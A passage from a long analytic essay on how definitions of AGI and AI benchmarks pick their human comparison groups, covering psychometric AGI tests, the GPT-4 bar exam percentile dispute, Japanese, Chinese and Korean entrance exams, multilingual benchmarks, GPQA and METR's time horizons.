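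Judging by GPT-5, a cultural point is unlikely to be the last one a model earns. Models learn facts and songs easily, and the rules allow a web search for current affairs. Models are earning the harder points too. GPT-5 missed the single point for adaptation, but GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which Hendrycks and colleagues link to that ability. If a cultural point did delay a verdict of AGI, the delay would probably be short.

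The weighting gives English usage three points and planning one, which is an odd ranking for a definition of general intelligence. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten abilities equally. A system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still gets nine points for speed, although it is doubtful whether something that can't retain new information is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they take no position on which abilities matter most in AI. They accept that other weights could be reasonable and that a system could score 90% with a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

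### Skilled adults and representative adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes two other reference populations: unskilled people and adults who have the skill in question. A system is "Emerging" at a task if it is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" if it reaches the 90th. The two highest levels are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". A Competent AGI must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks.

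Morris and colleagues would measure English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. The judge in Seoul would not be in the sample for that task, so her lack of English would not count as a failure of intelligence. The drawback is that the reference population changes from task to task. It includes nearly everyone for reading a bus timetable, but only a handful of specialists for translating Finnish into Swahili. A system at the median on both tasks has matched an ordinary person at the first and a professional at the second. If the list of tasks covers enough professions, no human is Competent at most of them. Morris and colleagues criticise an older definition for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?". They specify the people in their own levels, but leave the list of tasks to future benchmarks.

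Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the levels, went back to using one group for every task, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want to sample widely to capture the full range of human abilities, but they require this schooling because they also want to know how systems will do in real situations, which call for knowledge that people typically develop through formal education. The requirement excludes many of the people who made the research on culture and testing so informative, such as Luria's illiterate villagers and any market sellers who left school early.

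They don't name the country that the sample should represent. A footnote equates the requirement with an American high-school degree, but finishing high school is much more common in some countries than in others. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024), which compares chatbots with the average American, cites census figures showing that 9% of Americans aged 25 and over had no high-school diploma in 2022. At about the same time, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, roughly two-fifths of adults aged 25 to 64 in Portugal and more than half of those in Mexico had not finished upper secondary school.

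If the standard is the median adult with upper secondary education, it could easily be higher in a country with less schooling. Suppose two countries have the same spread of ability and their schools select pupils purely by ability. In the first, 91% of adults finish upper secondary school, so the median finisher is at about the 55th percentile of all adults. In the second, 45% finish, and the median finisher is at about the 78th percentile. On a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, a system would need about 511 points to match the median finisher in the first country and 576 in the second. Real schools also select by family income, region and year of birth, and some teach better than others, so the actual gap could be smaller or even reversed. Still, adults with upper secondary education clearly don't have the same level of ability everywhere.

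The framework from Burnell and colleagues is more neutral about language than the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. To show reading comprehension, a system needs to master "at least one language", which could be Korean just as well as English. Burnell and colleagues count any further languages as part of the system's knowledge of the world.

### Definitions that exclude most people

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, another LessWrong post, objects to requiring that an AGI be able to do anything that any human can do, and the objection applies to several of these standards. The requirement demands the abilities of Einstein and every other genius, even though it sounds like an ordinary human level. People can then describe AGI as a human milestone and call it distant because no model reaches a level that almost no human reaches. The post argues that a definition of general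 intelligence should include at least the average person, since people are the standard example of it.

Almost nobody could get full marks on the test from Hendrycks and colleagues. Full marks on either half of the Raven's puzzles are set at a level that only a tenth of the comparison population can reach. Full marks in mathematics require solving contest problems and knowing multivariate calculus. One point is for generating a short video, which nobody can do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to produce complicated images, but they keep the task because they consider it a critical part of general intelligence in the modern era.

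A definition can exclude most people even if it only requires above-median scores, provided it requires them on enough faculties. The lower of the two levels that Burnell and colleagues describe requires a score above the sample median on all ten faculties. If the ten scores were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would qualify. But mental abilities are positively correlated. If the scores follow bell curves and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would qualify. Each score then behaves like a number drawn for that faculty minus a number drawn once for the whole person, with all eleven numbers drawn independently from the same bell curve. All ten scores are above the median only when the person's number is the smallest of the eleven, which has a one in eleven chance.

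By the same reasoning, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outperform only one person in eleven on all ten. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above all ten medians matches the capabilities of at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but most people would still outperform the system on at least one.

A commenter on the LessWrong post argues the opposite, that a definition of AGI is bad if it includes most humans. The commenter says that the interesting things humanity does come from abilities most people lack, and that years of writing about the dangers of AGI concerned machines with those abilities. This seems right if the term is meant to mark when AI becomes able to transform or endanger the world, but wrong if it is meant to describe what kind of mind a system has. The reference population matters less for the commenter's purpose,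 because a new virus or a better chip design works the same way no matter who its designer was compared with.

Another commenter suggests comparing AI with the median human after a month of training. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, for example, yet one would expect an AGI to play a reasonable game. A month's training would remove many accidents of upbringing, such as whether someone has flown or heard "White Christmas", but it wouldn't be nearly enough to teach the judge English.

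### Whether a definition can be neutral

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that no amount of repair will make a definition of AGI neutral. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at the same time. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to say that it is good or desirable. Health and well-being are other examples.
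2. Anyone who defines or measures a thick concept has to decide where its boundaries lie and how to measure it, and ethical values inevitably enter into those decisions.
3. AGI is also a thick concept, because a definition must state which abilities count and what good performance is. It is a technology as well, and people have to decide which technologies are worth building.
4. Existing definitions do make choices that evidence alone can't settle, so people with different values can legitimately disagree about them.
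5. Therefore no definition of AGI is neutral.

Most of their paper supports the fourth step. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, although these are no harder to measure than mental ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" includes physical tasks, but requires a machine to make coffee in an average American home. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites Alison Gopnik's point that cognitive abilities can be in tension. Young children's changeable minds help them learn quickly and flexibly, but also make them poor long-term planners. If one ability comes at the expense of another, whoever writes a definition has to choose which to favor and can't just ask for more of everything.

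The argument seems sound, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks, because values may enter every definition of AGI without much changing which systems qualify. Health is a thick concept too, and doctors everywhere agree about a broken leg. To show that values matter in practice, one needs a system that reasonable definitions classify differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) offers such a case. It takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels, psychometric profiles or the efficiency of learning did not, and there was too little evidence to decide for economic definitions. One person did all the scoring,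 so the details are open to challenge. The definitions also disagreed because they measure different things, such as performance or learning, which has little to do with whose culture the tests reflect.

Defenders of these definitions can reply that they never claimed to have found the true nature of intelligence. Morris and colleagues say they want a "common language" for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, and they follow the example of the standard levels of driving automation for cars. On this view, a definition of AGI is a convention, like the zero on a thermometer. Anders Celsius put zero at the boiling point of water and others later moved it to the freezing point, but the choice disadvantages no one as long as everyone uses the same scale. Aguilera Briones connects this attitude with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of "explication". To explicate a vague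 everyday concept is to replace it with a more precise one that suits a purpose, and the replacement can be judged more or less useful but not false.

Morris and colleagues use their levels to place rival definitions of AGI on one scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who hold that AGI is already here, mean the Emerging level, while OpenAI's charter describes something closer to Exceptional. People who seem to disagree about the facts are using "AGI" for different levels. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) also uses the scale, to set out a path towards Expert AGI.

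Blili-Hamelin and colleagues anticipate this reply and doubt that the conventions are as modest as they sound. A language that is good for tracking progress may be bad for assessing risk, and someone must decide which risks are important before designing one for that purpose. They also cite critics of the levels of driving automation, who found that this apparently technical vocabulary had promoted automated cars as the future of transport. A standard becomes harder to question once institutions have built their work around it.

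A defender of conventions could accept all of that and still say that a convention does no harm as long as people know which one is in use. This position is strong where researchers publish full profiles, because a reader in Seoul can take the ten scores for GPT-5, ignore English usage, double the weight of memory and reach a different total. Whether to call the result AGI is then a minor question of naming.

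The comparison with thermometers fails when only the verdict is available, or when a contract or rule depends on it. Celsius can be converted into Fahrenheit because both scales measure the same thing, but no formula converts a score of 57% from Hendrycks and colleagues into one of the levels, or into a percentile among adults with upper secondary education. People subject to one of these standards therefore have a reason to care who chose it.

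Aguilera Briones therefore wants any candidate definition to come with an audit of who wrote it, who stands to gain, who certifies the result and who may revise it. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues would have mixed results in such an audit. None of the 33 authors lists an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. They invite anyone to grade a system and publish an estimate, which makes certification unusually open, but the four points for Raven's matrices depend on two sets of puzzles that the authors keep private.

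## School and professional examinations as measures of AI

OpenAI used marks from American examinations before Hendrycks and colleagues did. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported results on the GRE, Advanced Placement tests, the SAT (which American universities use for admissions) and the bar examination (which most American lawyers must pass to practise). Examinations are convenient for this purpose because the questions already exist and thousands of people have answered them. But every country has its own, and an Indian newspaper would more naturally give a model the JEE, which selects engineering students, or the UPSC papers for the civil service. A Chinese newspaper would choose the gaokao, the national university entrance examination.

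### From passing an examination to having the ability

People who treat a pass as evidence of ability rely on an argument that they seldom spell out:

1. The candidate answered enough of the questions correctly.
2. The questions are a fair sample of the subject, so the candidate would do about as well on others that the examiners could have set.
3. People who know a subject this well usually have related abilities that the examination leaves out, because the same years of schooling and practice develop them together.
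4. So the candidate can probably do the work for which the examination is a qualification.

The argument works fairly well for people. No bar examination tests whether a lawyer can remember what a client told her a few days earlier. Examiners can leave this out because almost anyone who can learn enough law to pass can also remember a conversation.

Exam questions may not be a fair sample of what a model can do, because past papers may be in its training data. It may therefore do better on those questions than on others from the same syllabus. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, adds that people sit the bar examination without books, whereas GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it effectively sat an open-book version. New questions solve the first problem. The Japanese cram-school company Nagase, for example, gave three models the University of Tokyo's 2026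 entrance papers on the days applicants sat them, before answers could spread online.

The assumption that abilities develop together fails more seriously than the others for a machine trained on the syllabus, and new questions don't fix it. Suppose that among law graduates, examination scores have a correlation of 0.5 with skill at interviewing clients. A graduate who scores two standard deviations above average on the examination would then be expected to be about one standard deviation above average at interviewing. But law graduates learned to talk to people long before they studied contracts, so their correlation can't be used to estimate the interviewing skill of a system that learned contract law some other way. Such abilities can be very uneven in a machine. On the test from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for science and none for long-term memory storage, a profile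 that would indicate a medical condition in a pupil.

David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Science News in early 2025 that passing the bar examination or medical boards gives few guarantees of expert performance in messy, real conditions. Models at the time still routinely made things up when asked to write legal briefs, whereas law graduates with good bar scores very rarely invent the cases they cite.

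The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues that studying for a test builds understanding in people, while optimising a model only makes it better at that specific test. This overstates the difference, because people also cram, and models have improved over the same few years on many different examinations, including several in East Asia that American developers had little reason to single out. A model's score on one examination is therefore some evidence about its other abilities. Researchers have to test models to find out how much evidence it is, since they can't determine this from correlations found among students.

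### GPT-4 and the American bar examination

The Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use, is marked out of 400, with half the points for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the essays. OpenAI said this was around the 90th percentile, and this became one of the most widely repeated claims about the model.

Martínez tried to find the source of the 90th-percentile figure. OpenAI's technical report documents its percentiles for other examinations but not this one. The most likely source is a footnote in an early draft by the researchers who had run the test, and VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* identifies their benchmark as the February 2019 examination in Illinois. Many February candidates are people who failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeat candidates. Repeat candidates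 score much lower than first-time candidates, so the February group is easier to beat.

The same score of 298 put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July candidates in Illinois. Martínez then estimated its position among all first-time candidates in the country. Their average is 287.6, and pass rates in New York imply a standard deviation of roughly 35, so GPT-4 was about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile. Among first-time candidates who passed, it was at about the 45th percentile. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below 298, so another 31% pass with a score below 298. They make up about 45% of the 69% who pass. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which matches the paper's figure for a score of 300.

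| Score out of 400 | Illinois, February | Illinois, July | First-time candidates | Those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 73rd percentile | 48th | 41st | 15th |
| 300 | 90th | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| 320 | 98th | 90th | 82nd | 74th |
| 350 | above 99th | above 99th | 96th | 94th |

GPT-4 appeared to do worse on the essays, where its 140 points put it at about the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 15th of those who passed. Even that score is doubtful, because the lawyers who marked the essays had no official rubric and reported no training in bar marking. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers from Maryland whose scores had not been published. VnExpress reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile.

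The wording of the prompt affected GPT-4's percentile rank almost as much as the choice of population did. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when Martínez simply asked it to answer each one, and 79.5% with a more careful prompt that included worked examples. Those scores correspond to about the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half of the examination.

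The right comparison group depends on what someone wants to know. A state deciding whether to license a candidate doesn't need a percentile, because it compares the score with a fixed pass mark. GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual one. A law firm wondering whether GPT-4 was as good as its lawyers would have learned more from the comparison with people who passed, but even they were newly qualified. Many lawyers with twenty years' experience would probably score lower than they did when they passed, because they have forgotten the fields they never practise, yet they would be much better lawyers than they were then. All four groups sat an American examination, so the percentiles give little idea of how GPT-4 compared with lawyers in Brazil or Japan.

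GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and the argument over its percentile is mainly of historical interest. The table suggests that the same argument would be hard to have about a much stronger model. The choice of population changes the result by 42 percentiles at 300 points, but by only about five at 350. Current models do extremely well on examinations that are much harder to pass than the bar, so their percentile is unlikely to depend much on which bar candidates they are compared with, except perhaps in the essays.

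### Entrance examinations in East Asia

In 2024, a year after OpenAI announced the bar exam result, the Tokyo company LifePrompt gave ChatGPT 4 the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. The model scored below the passing minimum, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*. An American who judged this generation of model by the bar exam would have reached the opposite conclusion from a Japanese reader who judged it by the Tokyo exam.

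Culture explains only part of this disagreement. The bar is a licensing exam, which Martínez estimates about 69% of first-time candidates pass. The University of Tokyo has a limited number of places and attracts many of Japan's strongest applicants, so the mark needed for admission depends on how well other applicants do. A Japanese model, too, might easily have passed the bar exam in 2023 and failed the Tokyo entrance exam.

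Japan had been using this examination as a test of AI for over a decade. As NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) explains, the National Institute of Informatics began the Todai Robot Project in 2011 ("Todai" is the university's nickname), hoping to reunify AI research, which had split into specialities in the 1980s. The project aimed for a high score on the national university admissions test by 2016 and a pass in the University of Tokyo's entrance examination in 2021. The hope of reunifying the field makes sense if abilities develop together, because a candidate who can handle history, physics and English would then seem to have some general ability. In practice, different partners worked on different subjects, and the results were uneven.

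Fujitsu (2016), one of the partners, reported a "deviation value" of 76.2 in mathematics on a mock Tokyo examination and 59.0 in physics on a mock national test. Japanese schools rank pupils by deviation value, which has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, 76.2 is in the top 0.5% and 59.0 is at about the 82nd percentile. The gap between the two subjects was probably wider, because people who take a mock examination for Tokyo tend to be stronger than those who take one for the national test. In 2019 an AI from the telecommunications company NTT, another partner, scored 185 points on the national English paper, a deviation value of 64.1, or about the 92nd percentile (National Institute of Informatics, *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*).

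General-purpose chatbots then overtook the specialised systems. ChatGPT's score on the national test, in the subjects that applicants to one of the University of Tokyo's humanities courses usually take, rose from 66% in 2024 to 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reports that LifePrompt blocked ChatGPT's access to search engines. On the university's own science mathematics paper, ChatGPT's score rose from 38 points to a perfect 120 in one year, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). Kyodo News says that ChatGPT first passed the whole examination in 2025, but Asia News Network quotes a company official who says that it was still outside the passing range that year.

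By 2026, the best AI models could clearly pass these examinations. In the latest results from Japan, China and South Korea, they matched or outscored the top human candidates.

| Examination | Model | Score | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo, science, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 503 of 550 | Best successful applicant: 453 |
| University of Tokyo, humanities, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 452 of 550 | Best successful applicant: 434 |
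| Gaokao in Guangdong, physics track, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek Spark X2 | 708 of 750 | Among the province's very top scorers |
| South Korea's CSAT, English reading and mathematics, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74 of 74 questions | Full marks |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 496 on the same University of Tokyo science examination as GPT-5.2, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. In a separate test by Nagase, described in *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 all scored above 80% on both the science and the humanities papers, where a pass usually takes about 60%.

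The change in China was just as fast. In 2024 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave the gaokao to seven models, including GPT-4o, and they averaged only 36% in mathematics, according to Asia News Network's *AI scores high in China’s ‘gaokao’ language tests, low in math* (2024). The 2026 result comes from Yangcheng Evening News' *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). A research institute at the Guangzhou newspaper tested eight models in every subject, and two experienced teachers marked the written answers without knowing which model wrote them. The institute pieced the exam papers together from versions circulating online and used another province's geography paper, so the totals are approximate.

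The Korean test was informal. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reports that a journalist gave the questions to several chatbots, with different settings and tools, and checked their answers against the official key. The paid version of Claude answered every question correctly in an estimated five minutes or less. The free version of ChatGPT answered all 28 English questions correctly but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. Pupils could therefore disagree about whether AI can pass the CSAT depending on whether they have a paid subscription.

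### What the markers still took points off for

The marks that models still lose are more closely tied to national customs than their total scores are. In Tokyo, GPT-5.2 scored 90% in English but only 25% on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history. Nagase noticed a related weakness in Japanese history, where applicants have to explain an old document in the terms that historians use, but the models tended just to summarise it. In Guangdong, some models solved mathematics problems correctly with methods from beyond the school syllabus, which could lose them marks for working. The lowest-scoring Chinese essay got 53 out of 60. Its theme was that heroes are ordinary people who step forward, and the teachers took off two points because they found it unremarkable.

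A marker elsewhere might have rewarded the unfamiliar method or liked the essay. Following these conventions is a useful skill for a pupil who wants a place at a Chinese university, but it is weak evidence about how a machine reasons. The conventions also matter less as scores rise, since a total can be excellent even if the essay loses seven points.

In the Guangdong results, Claude tied for first place in the physics track but came fifth in the history track, which includes more local content. Only Spark X2, a Chinese model, scored above 700 in that track. The history results do not show a general advantage for Chinese models, because Gemini and ChatGPT came second and third, and three of the five Chinese models finished below all three American ones.

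Results from professional examinations outside the United States are similar to the school results. The Japan Science and Technology Agency describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 answered three years of questions from Japan's veterinary licensing examination. It scored 92.9% on the original Japanese text, against a pass mark of 60% to 70%. Some answers to these past papers may have been in its training data, and the score does not measure practical skills such as handling frightened animals.

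### Questions that depend on where people live

Examinations in different countries differ in both language and content. A model may fail a Greek medical exam because it reads Greek badly or because it doesn't know Greek clinical rules, and these problems have different remedies. Researchers separate the two by holding either language or content constant.

MMLU is a widely used set of English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which developers often translate to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues had 200 annotators review 50 questions from each subject, with at least three people reviewing each question. The annotators judged that 792 of the 2,850 questions (28%) require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that depend on geography, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. Of those that depend on culture,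 86.5% concern the West, and about three-quarters of these concern the United States.

The 28% includes questions about India and Iraq, so the paper overstates its finding when it says at one point that the whole 28% requires knowledge of Western cultures. The share is 68% in the humanities but about 3% in science and mathematics. Some of the cultural sensitivity would be easy to remove. Every question in the "moral scenarios" subject counts as culturally sensitive because the instructions mention moral standards in the US.

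Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models in 42 languages and compared how the models ranked on the full sample and on each kind of question. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the culturally neutral questions, compared with 5.7 on the culturally sensitive ones. They take this as evidence that Western content distorts rankings, and it probably does to some extent. However, the neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the overall ranking more closely. The culturally sensitive set is also less than half as large, which makes its rankings noisier. Most of its questions come from the humanities and social sciences, so some models may have moved up because they are good at social science.

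*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects 197,243 questions, in their 44 original languages, from 1,926 examinations in 52 countries. The examinations range from school history to medical licences and driving tests. GPT-4o, the best model tested, answered about 77% correctly.

The most useful comparison in INCLUDE is between history examinations in the same language, some on the region's own history and others on world history. GPT-4o did better on world history in every language with both kinds except Telugu. Poor reading can't explain the difference, because the language is the same. The obvious explanation is that GPT-4o lacks local knowledge, but the local papers may be harder for everyone, since Armenian schools, for example, presumably teach Armenian history in more detail than any other. The Persian results follow a similar pattern, with GPT-4o scoring 43.2% on professional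 certification examinations but over 66% in geography and sociology.

Some of the differences between languages came from a limit on the length of answers rather than from knowledge. Romanou and colleagues found that in certain languages GPT-4o explained the background at length before choosing an answer, and a tight limit cut it off. When they raised the limit from 50 to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), its average score rose by 3.1 percentage points, but its score rose by 17.2 points in Uzbek and 13.1 in Armenian. An evaluator who kept the shorter limit and couldn't read Uzbek might have concluded that the model knew little about Uzbekistan.

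### Comprehension without local knowledge

Researchers can test language ability separately from local knowledge by using questions that require no knowledge of any place. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) used 40 short puzzles of this kind. In one, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the reader must say whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted the English puzzles into 11 other languages, each working in their native language. In every language, 40 native speakers answered each question three times, and GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 did the same in 40 separate runs.

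The native speakers were right 94% to 98% of the time in all 12 languages, which suggests the translations were sound, since a badly translated puzzle should have confused people too. The models' accuracy varied much more, from 91% to 94% in Spanish, 75% to 91% in English and 63% to 72% in Greek to only 51% to 59% in Japanese, where guessing would give 50%. Only GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian matched the native speakers. No model did best in English, which counts against the common assumption that models do better in languages that resemble English more. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the way models split text into tokens may suit Spanish and Italian better. Models seem to reach the same accuracy in languages with other scripts only when those languages have many more speakers, and presumably much more text.

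These three models are no longer current, and the Japanese result in particular looks out of date. GPT-5.2 outscored every successful applicant to the University of Tokyo, which it probably could not have done if it were close to guessing about who deceived whom in a Japanese sentence. The test conditions also differed. Moskvina and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which earlier work had found to favour the models of the time, whereas GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons at length before it replies. Most of the gap in comprehension seems to have closed within about two years, at least for Japanese, although the University of Tokyo's history questions remained difficult.

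Model rankings can change with the language of the test, even when every model performs well. A 2025 University of Hong Kong report, *LLM Reasoning*, compared 36 models on reasoning tasks in Chinese and placed ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro first, narrowly ahead of GPT-5. Buyers who work in Chinese may therefore have good reason to choose a different model from those who work in English.

Japanese, Chinese and Korean have an advantage over most languages because their speakers have put enormous amounts of text online. Singh and colleagues found that models' scores on culturally neutral questions varied about twice as much among languages with little online text, such as Malagasy, Nyanja and Hausa, as among languages with a great deal of it. Average scores were also much lower in the languages with little text. Translation quality may partly explain these differences, since eight of the 13 languages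 in that group had only machine translations. The models date from 2024, and newer ones are surely better. But a perfect score on an examination in Korean is still weak evidence of how well a model would understand one in Malagasy.

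## Degrees, elite universities and recruited experts as the standard

AI developers compare their systems with people who hold credentials as well as with people sitting examinations. A company may call its model "PhD-level". Test designers may count questions as hard because people with doctorates struggle with them, and may use credentials to select people for the human baseline that a system has to beat.

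### "PhD-level" and "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known description of this sort in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defined "powerful AI" as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He repeated the definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked readers to imagine a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel laureates.

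Three of Amodei's five fields, programming, mathematics and engineering, have no Nobel Prize. He might mean a laureate from another field, but that standard is much easier to meet, because a laureate in medicine may never have written a program. Swedish and Norwegian committees choose the laureates, and most winners of the science prizes have worked in North America or Western Europe. Using a prize with these regional ties probably does no harm, because readers would picture much the same ability if he had named a Japanese prize, and neither prize comes with a score that a system could match.

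In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), OpenAI wrote that its model o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a set of science questions. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the set, and o1 outscored them. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

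Even within the test, "PhD-level" fitted some subjects better than others. On a single attempt, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, and 77.3% overall. Human experts average about 70% on these questions, according to Romero and colleagues. A chemist who took "PhD-level" to describe o1's ability in chemistry may therefore have expected too much.

### How GPQA measures difficulty

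Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 four-option multiple-choice questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with web access and an average of over half an hour per question.

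Random guessing would score 25%. If people guess at random when they don't know an answer, the outsiders' score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, and the experts' score of 65% means they knew about 53%. The gap is good evidence that the questions require specialist training. It is weaker evidence that the degree itself matters, because the "PhD-level" group included students who had not yet earned one, and a physicist with a doctorate would presumably do no better than the other outsiders on the biology questions.

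The 198 Diamond questions are those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. The checkers' score on Diamond is therefore 100% by construction, so a fair baseline needs new people. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a list of benchmarks, nevertheless describes Diamond as a test on which PhD experts score 65%. A model that scored 68% would have been above "PhD level" by that figure but below it by the 70% from Romero and colleagues. The difference no longer matters for leading models. David Rein, GPQA's lead author, said in September 2025 that models had mostly saturated it, meaning they scored about as high as anyone could.

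### The people behind the time horizon

Rein also worked on METR's study of time horizons, where recruited experts supply the unit of measurement. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimate it with the equation

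P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time people take to do the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. The equation resembles the Rasch model, but human working time takes the place of a difficulty estimated from the answers, and each system has its own β, a term that the Rasch model doesn't have. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. This doesn't mean that o3 worked for 110 minutes, since systems usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

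Increasing the time a task takes humans by the same multiple does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

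For the longer tasks, METR paid outside contractors, recorded their screens and offered bonuses for success and speed. Its own employees did the 66 shortest tasks, which take seconds. Kwa and colleagues describe their participants as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Most had attended a university in the world's top 100.

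In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein explained that METR doesn't time people picked at random because they don't do these tasks in real life, so their times would be little evidence of what work a system could take over. The host, Daniel Filan, worried that timing only people with the right training hides differences in difficulty. For example, people who know how to solve a certain differential equation may need no longer than other people need to multiply 67 by 34. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of steps a task requires. The years a contractor spent learning to program therefore don't count toward the time recorded for a task.

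### Employers as credentials

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) describe their experts by where they had worked. Their benchmark measures how well a researcher designs experiments and interprets the results in eight AI research tasks. The same coding agent runs the experiments for both people and models. The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started.

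At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The standard therefore depends on how many people try. On average, the best of three people picked at random from a group is at the group's 75th percentile, and the best of ten is at the 91st. Jaffe and Sherburn had an average of three experts per task, so they could have set a considerably harder standard by recruiting more people with the same backgrounds.

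The published descriptions of these expert groups are quite thin.

| | OpenAI's experts on GPQA Diamond | METR's participants | TasteVal's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | PhDs | Most attended a world top-100 university | Not stated |
| Experience | Not stated | About five years on average | Research related to the task |
| Institutions named | None | None | Five employers |
| Nationality | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
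| First language | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Kwa and colleagues refer readers to a separate paper for more about the participants in one of their task collections. More detail would take little space. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of how well people and models predict the results of scientific experiments, gives its experts' degrees, fields and main countries in one paragraph. The percentages are consistent with a group of 39 people, 29 of them with doctorates. On that count, thirteen came from the United States, seven from Argentina, six from the United Kingdom, three from Mexico and two from Colombia.

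The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to state how they recruited their human participants. For experts, developers must also report the participants' field and either their level of education or their relevant professional experience. These details would help a reader judge how skilled a group was, but the standard does not require developers to report nationality or language.

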